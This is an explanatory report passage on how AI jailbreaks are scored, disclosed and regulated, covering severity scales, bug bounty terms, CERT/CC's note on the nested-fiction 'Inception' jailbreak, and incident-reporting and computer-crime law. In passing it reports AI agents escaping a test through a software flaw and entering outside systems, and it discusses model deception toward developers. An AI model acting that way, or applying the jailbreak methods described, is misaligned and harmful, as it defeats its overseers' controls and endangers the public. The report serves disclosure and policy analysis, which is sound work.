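A scorer could avoid the zero score by counting a broken guardrail as a loss of integrity, as Qi and colleagues do. The table shows the scores for a jailbreak that anyone could easily carry out over the internet.

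| How the scorer treats the broken guardrail | Impact | Ease | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of integrity | 0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Low loss of integrity | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| High loss of integrity | 3.6 | 3.9 | 7.5 |

So the same jailbreak could score anything from harmless to high, depending on a definition that researchers dispute. Counting it as an integrity loss also gives the poem and the nerve agent the same score, unless the scorer considers the outside harm that CVSS leaves out.

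CVSS works much better when an attack on a model reaches data or tools. EchoLeak could expose a company's files, so CVSS could score it, and it received a CVE number like any other flaw. According to Kumari, Microsoft generally advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. This helps a company assess the risk from its own assistant, but is less useful for a chatbot whose answer might do harm months later, somewhere the company can't see.

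### When a jailbreak counts as fixed

Apache's programmers could find and remove the feature that caused Log4Shell. Jailbreaks have no such feature behind them, so developers retrain part of the system and measure how often the attack still works.

A jailbreak counts as fixed when its success rate is low enough to accept. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts, roughly what Anthropic claims for Fable 5's new one, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may suspend the account before the 100th try. A working patch for a software flaw, by contrast, usually blocks every attempt to exploit it.

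A fix can also disappear when a new model resists jailbreaks less well than the previous one, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2. Software makers guard against this by rerunning old attacks on each new version, and AI developers can do the same with old jailbreaks.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether a jailbreak has been fixed. For a software flaw, a CVE entry usually lists the affected versions, and a company can look up which version it has installed. But a hosted model's classifiers can change overnight while the product keeps its name. A researcher can only find out whether a jailbreak still works by trying it again, which may break the developer's terms of use.

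### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it is developing with its Project Glasswing partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Whoever rates a jailbreak gives it marks on four axes:

- **Capability gain** earns full marks only for output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
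- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can get zero.

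Capability gain and ease of weaponisation both involve expertise, but the first concerns skill at hacking and the second concerns skill at handling language models. A jailbreak might require an expert in prompting to use it and still produce nothing that a competent hacker would want.

The rater adds the marks to get a level from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, critical. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the highest totals fall into CJS-4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

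If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which the rater may raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include that the jailbreak produced one output that is alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, that it has no quick fix, or that it becomes worse when combined with other jailbreaks that haven't been fixed.

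The developer's discretion to raise a rating makes up for a weakness in adding scores together. A jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly but is broad, easy and public could get a higher total than one that produces a single devastating exploit after weeks of expert effort. Without that discretion, the developer might have to treat the second jailbreak as the smaller problem.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that uncovered the flaw in December 2021 would be scored on the other axes and get a serious rating. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0 without being scored on the other axes, although the model does essentially the same thing in both cases.

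Log4Shell's CVSS score, by contrast, is still 10.0, because CVSS rates what the flaw does to an unpatched computer, and that hasn't changed since 2021. A CJS rating is closer to a judgement of how much difference the jailbreak makes at the time it is rated, so an old rating is hard to interpret without its date.

The moving baseline seems right for deciding how urgently to act. But if a rival released a very capable model with weak guardrails, jailbreaks of everyone else's models would become less severe on this scale, even though the world would have become more dangerous.

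### The Frontier Model Forum's scale

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also rates only cyber jailbreaks. A rater scores each of four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up the jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the framework before then.

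| | Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Jailbreak Rating Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Top mark for capability gain | Expert-level help with severe consequences | About the ability of the same model without safeguards |
| Lowest mark for breadth or scope | Works on one vulnerability | Works for one action or target |
| Top mark for ease of use | The model does most of the work | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
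| Lowest mark for ease of discovery | Months of specialist work, or a secret with a trusted reporter | Very high computing costs, special access or special equipment |
| Zero capability gain | The rating stops at "informational" | Ordinary policies and security ratings apply |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar. Anthropic co-founded the Forum, but the publication found no confirmation that Anthropic was involved in the new framework.

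The Forum and Anthropic differ most in how they define the top mark for capability gain. The Forum compares a jailbroken model with the same model running without safeguards. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol might qualify, because the model kept almost all of its hacking ability. But a jailbreak could also unlock a weak model's full abilities and still give an attacker nothing new. The Forum's framework gives zero when existing tools are just as good, so a rater has to compare the jailbroken model with those tools before comparing it with the unguarded model. Anthropic's top mark avoids this problem because it requires expert-level help, which a weak model couldn't produce.

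The Forum also limits the other components more tightly. Its capability gain score sets both a floor and a ceiling for them, so a trivial jailbreak shouldn't get a high rating just because it is famous and easy. Anthropic relies more on the rater's judgement, which can only raise the rating.

Both scales combine how bad a jailbreak is and how likely attackers are to use it into a single rating, which loses information a developer needs. The same rating might go to a grave jailbreak known only to one trusted researcher and a milder one spreading on social media, though the first calls for a careful repair and the second needs blocking today. Software security has separate tools for these questions. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws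 lessons from both.

### Mozilla's score

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs a bug bounty called 0DIN that pays people who find weaknesses in AI models. According to 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion*, it receives hundreds of submissions a month and ranks them with its own Jailbreak Evaluation Framework. The formula is simple enough to work by hand:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

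Each term is a fraction between 0 and 1. The first three are the shares of tested vendors, models and forbidden subjects for which the technique works, and fidelity measures how fully the answers deliver the forbidden content. In the worked example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95.

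The formula has no term for capability gain. A technique that got every model to recite a public library book could score 10, if the book covered subjects the models were meant to refuse. Suppose another technique gives perfect answers, but only on one subject and only from one vendor's best model. 0DIN sets the subject term to zero when nobody can adapt a technique to other kinds of content, so with the same five vendors and ten models, this technique scores 3.65, even if its answers are the most dangerous any model has produced.

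Scoring a jailbreak by the number of models it works on is practical, because a bounty programme has to rank hundreds of reports a month and counting models is much quicker than finding out whether an answer would help a terrorist. The score reflects reasonably well how widely a technique works, but it is a poor measure of danger.

### Developers grading their own failures

The developer of a jailbroken model usually decides how serious the jailbreak was. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that this leads developers to understate the problem. Companies advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, and many grade reports by unpublished rules. One developer might put a jailbreak in its top category while another considers it minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release and would have a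 larger role if outsiders did more of the grading. But readers can easily check FAR.AI's complaint in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. Such a comparison can show that a model has improved, but not that it is secure.

Software makers also score their own flaws, and not always leniently. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a higher score than the National Vulnerability Database did, and outsiders could see the difference because both used a public formula and published their reasoning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's scale for a similar reason. They want other developers to join the work and extend it beyond cyberattacks.

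A public formula helps less if only the developer can supply the most important number, the capability gain. Anyone who knows a jailbreak can check whether it is already public or works on several tasks. To judge the capability gain, an outsider needs the full conversations and has to find out whether other models and tools could have done the same work. A developer can also end the scoring by giving zero for capability gain, and the rule against lowering a rating doesn't prevent this because it applies only after the developer has given the marks.

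Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 shows how much the rating depends on this mark. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same work, the jailbreak would be CJS-0, which fits the company's argument in June. Officials were more worried about a refined version of the jailbreak. Anthropic's draft lets a rater raise a rating, but it is less clear whether that applies once the rating has stopped at zero.

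The criticism seems right about capability gain but much weaker about the other axes. The Forum's framework doesn't resolve it either, because the Forum's members are developers. A shared scale would, however, make it easier to notice when one member always gives low scores. An independent expert who checked only the capability gain score would remove most of the problem.

### Who accepts which reports

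A researcher who finds a way into a company's servers can usually report it through a reporting programme, as Hacktron AI did at OpenAI and Cathedral did at Anthropic. Many of these programmes exclude jailbreaks. The table shows where a researcher could report a jailbreak in August 2026, based mostly on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description of the terms.

| Organisation | Jailbreaks it accepted | Conditions |
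|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Those involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, weapons programme | The same kinds | Much the same |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no non-disclosure agreement and no payment |
| Google | None in its bounty | Users can flag a reply inside the product |
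| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | None in its bounty | Researchers can write to a safety email address |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | |
| 0DIN (Mozilla) | Jailbreaks of many vendors' models | Pays bounties |

Microsoft's handling of EchoLeak shows how the company responds when a model leaks a customer's files, but not how it would respond to a jailbreak that produced only text.

The non-disclosure agreements are broad. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Secrecy is sensible while a method for getting weapon instructions still works, but it is harder to justify once the developer has blocked the method, especially if the same one works on a competitor's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point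 out that a researcher bound by such an agreement may not be free to warn the competitor.

Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can manage without such terms. Researchers may publish after agreeing the timing with the company, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the programme after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. The subject may also play a part, because security researchers have published software flaws for decades and defenders benefit from reading about them, whereas far fewer people need to know how someone got a model to discuss nerve agents.

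Google has defended its approach by arguing that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which a bounty wouldn't speed up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Individual reports are useful, since Anthropic blocked most uses of Amazon's technique within weeks. But the UK AI Security Institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had repaired earlier ones.

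Google's alternative is poorly suited to serious reports. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it, they could mark a reply as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content. Neither option let them explain the method behind the reply, and the form carried a warning that Google might take no action. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's email address, with partly blacked-out evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

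Developers may also have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone who sues the company. Researchers have legal worries too, because looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a developer's terms, and protections for security research may not cover this work.

### CERT/CC's note on two jailbreaks

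A flaw in shared software can affect dozens of companies at once. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of such flaws, told the companies concerned, and published a notice once they have had time to respond. CERT/CC applied this process to chatbots in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

One of the jailbreaks, which its finder named Inception, places one fictional scene inside another. It worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The other asks the model how it should not answer a question, and it worked on seven of those eight. Each jailbreak used almost identical wording on every service where it worked.

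CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025 and published its note 50 days later. It notified X, whose service is Grok, only 17 days before publication. The general part of the note mentions statements and fixes by several companies, but the entries for individual companies contain just one statement, from DeepSeek. The note lists the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "unknown". It gives no CVE number or CVSS score.

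DeepSeek's entry shows how badly a form designed for software flaws fits jailbreaks. The note lists DeepSeek's chatbot among the services that Inception affects. DeepSeek examined the example it received and concluded that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in it, so nothing had leaked. The company accepted that this was "a traditional jailbreak attack" but did not consider it a flaw in the system's architecture, so the form gives its status as "not affected".

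The CERT Coordination Center judged the jailbreaks to be "of low severity on their own" but warned that the number of services involved made an attack more likely. 0DIN's formula would have given them a high score because so many services were involved. Under Anthropic's scale and the Forum's, someone would first have to find out what the answers would let an attacker do that the attacker couldn't already do.

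### The jailbreak that Anthropic called resolved

Inception came up again in December 2026. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a report from a Greek technology news site, describes a researcher's complaint that Anthropic had stopped answering him. In July, he and collaborators at CERT/CC had described seven jailbreaks that got language models to give dangerous information on subjects including petrol bombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment. He reported the two that worked on Claude to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

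A few days before Anthropic went public, he tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic did not respond to his reports. It is unclear whether the company has replied since.

If this is the same Inception as in the 2025 note, Anthropic had known about it for about 20 months. "Resolved" might have meant only that someone had closed the file, or a fix might have worked on one model but not carried over to the next. Neither explanation would excuse the company if the original wording still worked, because rerunning an old prompt is about the easiest test there is. None of the subjects falls under Anthropic's open programme, which takes only cyber jailbreaks, so the researcher may also have had no good way to report the problem again.

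The complaint is less informative about how dangerous the jailbreak is. Instructions for making a petrol bomb are easy to find. Advice on enriching uranium would be much more serious if it were accurate and hard to find elsewhere, but a model can sound confident on the subject and be wrong. The researcher also links Anthropic's silence to the Claude agents that got into outside organisations' systems. That link looks weak, since nobody had jailbroken those agents.

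### Proposed reforms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept jailbreak reports all year round and on every serious kind of harm. Non-disclosure agreements could cover the exact prompts and harmful replies, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a deadline. The agreements would also let them tell governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish their grading rules, and ideally a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

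They also want developers to exchange jailbreaks and fixes routinely. The Frontier Model Forum already provides a channel for this through an information-sharing agreement it announced in March 2025, and it published a progress update in February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much the companies use the channel.

Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software flaws. It would take in reports, grade them on one scale, notify every affected developer at once, and pay finders from a fund supplied by the developers. It would also publish how long each developer takes to fix its models. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports straight into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on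 developers choosing to respond, which most had not visibly done in 2025.

A publication deadline works well for software because it pushes the maker to finish a patch, and publishing the details afterwards does limited harm to people who have installed the patch. A jailbreak may never be completely fixed, and its details could help someone devise a variant. The best available answer seems to be Barton-Cooper and Gleave's compromise of publishing the jailbreak's existence and the time taken to fix it, but not the prompts. That would have let the public see that Inception had still not been fixed without showing anyone how to use it.

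A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, some of them not yet fixed. Anyone who broke into it could use them all, so the clearinghouse would need the kind of access controls that protect model weights.

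## What the law requires after each kind of failure

A developer that learns of a dangerous jailbreak can usually decide whether to tell the authorities. If a thief copies customers' records, European law normally gives the developer three days to report the theft. Developers that have signed an EU code of practice have five days to report a theft of model weights, but California's law on advanced AI requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

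| Event, assuming nobody has been hurt | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak gives a user weapon instructions | No report | No report |
| A thief copies a leading model's weights | Report within 5 days, if the developer signed the code | No report under the AI laws |
| A thief copies customers' personal data | Report within 72 hours, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Notice to customers, if the state's breach law lists that kind of data |

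### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The cause can be an accident, so the ChatGPT bug of March 2023 could count even though nobody had broken in. The company responsible must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for failing to notify it of the March 2023 bug. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

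A jailbreak that produces only weapon instructions discloses nobody's personal data, so the GDPR doesn't require a report. But if an employee jailbreaks an assistant into showing a colleague's salary, that is a personal data breach. Prompt injection can also cause one. If criminals had used EchoLeak to steal personal data from a European company, the company would have had to consider notifying its regulator, even though the flaw was in Microsoft's product.

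A supplier that handles data for another company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay. European regulators generally count the company's 72-hour reporting deadline from when the supplier tells it, so a slow supplier can delay the notice to everyone else.

Stealing weights may also be a personal data breach. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If a thief could extract people's details from the stolen file, the developer might have to notify the data protection authority as well as the AI regulator.

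In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these rules by extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk to people is high.

American states have their own breach laws, which usually list the kinds of data they cover. California's list includes a name together with a Social Security number, and an email address together with its password. A stolen chat about someone's divorce is personal data under the GDPR but might not fit any category on a state's list. Since January 2026, companies have generally had 30 days to tell affected Californians about a breach.

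### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable ones. It addresses jailbreaks mainly by requiring developers to run adversarial tests on these models. It also requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, which is its main safeguard against weight theft. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

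The Act doesn't define "adequate". The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

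The Code sets a reporting deadline for each kind of serious incident. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The five-day deadline covers the exfiltration of weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. Developers have ten days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment.

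Of these texts, only the Code sets a deadline for reporting stolen weights before they have caused harm. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A developer whose complete model was stolen could hardly deny that the breach was serious. It could more easily dispute this if the intruder had recovered only the model's last layer, the part that Carlini and colleagues recovered through ordinary queries.

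Most of the Code's provisions on weights concern preventing theft. Developers must say which attackers their security is meant to stop. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they must also check the backgrounds of people who could access unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and build isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) adds encryption and limits on unmonitored access by employees. It exempts models less capable than an open-weight model already on the market, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

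A jailbreak that harms nobody is not a serious incident under the Code. But the Code expects safeguards to withstand jailbreak attempts, and developers must update their risk report to the Commission's AI Office if they learn something that seriously undermines the report. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might do that. The AI Office could learn of a major jailbreak this way, though the developer would decide whether it was serious enough to require an update.

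The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In August it also sent information requests about security practices, which makes sense to do before a theft because a fine afterwards would not recover the weights.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

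- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become reality
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

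A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A jailbreak that causes no harm is not on the list of incidents developers must report, and even some harmful jailbreaks may not be. Suppose a jailbroken chatbot helps one person fatally poison another. Nobody stole the weights, the model was under control, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, so on a plain reading the developer does not have to report it. If the same model escaped the developer's control and injured one person, the developer would have to report that.

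The injury requirement makes even less sense for stolen weights. A developer can't see what a thief does with a copy, so it may never learn that someone used its model to hurt people. By the time it could prove a link, it would probably be too late to warn anyone.

California also has a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life, but only for events that already count as critical safety incidents. A developer that finds an unused jailbreak for making nerve agents doesn't have to report it under either deadline. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially the same form. This exclusion is a legal version of capability gain, but it applies only to information available from sources other than foundation models, the general-purpose models the law is concerned with. Anthropic's argument that rival models could match what Amazon's researchers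 got from Fable 5 therefore would not help it use this exclusion.

Under California's law, deception by a model is the only kind of incident a developer may have to report even if it causes no harm. The law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a test. It is arguable whether they deceived their developer. Reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has filed one. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of the reports starting 1 January 2027.

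The legislature left these gaps on purpose. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made to satisfy opponents. One limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York started with a broader definition. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered theft of weights, critical failure of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. An event could qualify even if no one was hurt, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. A serious jailbreak might have qualified as a failed control.

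Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, largely to match California's. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law, so a jailbreak that harms nobody doesn't have to be reported in New York either. Legislators won a shorter deadline than Hochul had proposed, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, which can start when they have good reason to believe that one has happened. California gives them 15 days from discovering one. New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

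Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It also copies California's definition, so it doesn't require a harmless jailbreak to be reported. It sets a 72-hour deadline, as New York's law does. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Summaries of these laws can mislead. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as a reportable event but omits the condition that the access must result in death or injury. A company relying on that summary would report more than the law requires, which is the safer mistake, but a citizen might wrongly assume that the state would learn of every theft of weights.

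The table sets out the main reporting duties.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, notice to the regulator | Personal data breach, unless unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| GDPR, notice to victims | High risk to people | Without undue delay | The people affected |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
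| Code of Practice | Critical infrastructure disrupted | 2 days | AI Office |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltrated weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
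| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| All three state laws | Critical safety incident with imminent danger to life | 24 hours | Police or another suitable safety agency |

A jailbreak can still expose a developer to penalties under the state laws. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could face a penalty if it promises to test its guardrails before each release and skips the tests, or if it says the guardrails hold when it knows they don't, even if nobody uses the jailbreak. Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028, but its ban on false statements doesn't depend on one.

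### Who is liable

After a jailbreak, the user is responsible for any crime committed with the answer, and the developer can close the account for breaking its terms. The law is less settled on whether the developer must also compensate victims. American courts are still deciding how ordinary negligence and product liability law apply to chatbots, and a developer can argue that the user defeated its safeguards on purpose. New York's law expressly lets large developers argue that someone else was responsible.

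The EU has weakened that defence. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. If a defect in a product and a third party's actions together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains liable to the victim. A victim would still have to show that the guardrails were defective, which is hard when every developer's guardrails can fail.

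A person who steals weights may be liable under both computer-crime and trade secret law. Trade secret law is particularly useful against insiders who already had access. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. The developer that lost the weights is mainly a victim, but it could be penalized if it broke its own security promises or failed to make a required report.

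After a data breach, the company that held the data can be liable to its customers as well as to regulators. The GDPR, for example, gives people a right to compensation for harm from a violation. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, penalties go to the state. The Illinois law rules out private lawsuits under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and New York's law gives victims no right to sue under it either. Both laws cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

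Liability is hardest to assign when agents break into a system without anyone telling them to attack. The main US computer-crime law generally requires intent, and a court cannot convict a model. Prosecutors would probably have to show that someone at the developer meant the agents to enter the victim's systems, or knew that they would. The victim could more easily sue for negligence, because it could argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care in setting up the test.

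### Whether a jailbreak is a computer crime

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. This clearly applies to someone who does so by logging in with a stolen password or key, as Microsoft says the Storm-2139 network did. The law also covers people who are allowed to use a computer but "exceed authorized access", which it defines as obtaining or altering information they are not entitled to obtain or alter. Whether this definition covers a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot is unsettled.

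The leading case is Van Buren v. United States, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login gave him access to the database, but his department forbade using it for personal purposes. The Court ruled, six to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. If a person may open a file, opening it for a bad reason is not a crime under this law, though it may break another. The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who break workplace computer rules.

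On this reasoning, an ordinary jailbreak is not a crime under the Act. A paying customer may send requests to the model and read its replies. The developer's terms forbid certain uses, but so did the policy of Van Buren's department, and breaking that policy did not violate the Act. The customer opens no closed file or database, and the forbidden answer doesn't exist until the model writes it, so it is hard to see how the customer could have broken into part of the computer to get it.

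A prosecutor could reply that a classifier that blocks a request is a technical barrier, so a user who disguises the request to get past it is bypassing a closed gate. The Court also left open, in a footnote, whether gates must be technical or can consist of contracts and policies. If contracts count, a developer's ban on jailbreaks might count as a closed gate.

In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), the legal scholars Kendra Albert and Jonathon Penney and the security researcher Ram Shankar Siva Kumar apply Van Buren to prompt-based attacks. They find the law unclear, which concerns them because people who test models for safety use the same techniques as attackers and can't be sure their work is legal.

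The argument that a jailbreak is not a crime seems stronger for an ordinary chatbot, whose guardrails restrict what people can ask for rather than who can use the system. Trusted access programmes weaken the argument. If OpenAI lets only verified security professionals use a model's hacking abilities, and someone else disguises a request to reach them, the classifier looks much more like a closed gate, because it is enforcing a limit on who may use those abilities.

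The legal case also gets stronger when a jailbreak reaches stored data. An employee who tricks an assistant into opening a colleague's salary file has obtained information from a file that was off limits. But if only a line in the system prompt protected the file, a court would have to decide whether an instruction to a language model counts as a barrier to access. A company that sets proper permissions would therefore have a stronger legal case as well as better security.

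The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't always follow the distinction between jailbreaks and intrusions. An employee who is allowed to open a weights file but not to take it home commits an intrusion when he copies it. After Van Buren v. United States, this may not be a crime under the Act, because he was allowed to open the file. Prosecutors would probably use trade secret law instead.

In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for allegedly using prompts to extract the AI's system prompt. OpenEvidence claimed that this broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, among other laws. It also alleged that someone at Pathway had used a doctor's identification number to gain access, so the case was not only about jailbreaking. No US appeals court appears to have ruled on whether a jailbreak alone is illegal.

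### Protection for researchers

In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people doing good-faith security research. The policy covers researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw and take care to avoid harm. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can change it.

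It is also unclear how far the policy covers jailbreaks. A researcher who looks for a way to steal chat logs is plainly testing security, but one who checks whether a model gives racist answers or advice on poisons may be testing something the department doesn't consider a security flaw. DeepSeek made a similar distinction when it told CERT/CC that the Inception jailbreak was not an architectural flaw.

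Copyright law creates another risk, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the US Copyright Office recommends exemptions. In 2024 researchers and their supporters asked for one that would cover AI red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), including tests for bias and other harmful outputs. The Office recommended against it, finding that the obstacles the researchers described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms, came mainly from the companies' own rules and not from the Act's ban on bypassing.

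The decision left researchers without a clear assurance of legal protection, but it didn't make jailbreaks illegal. A researcher needs no exemption if a prompt doesn't bypass an access control. A copyright exemption also would not have stopped developers from suspending researchers' accounts.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed a remedy for both problems: developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Hundreds of researchers supported the idea in an open letter. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a standard promise that developers can adopt. These protections are voluntary, so a researcher has to check each company's terms before starting.

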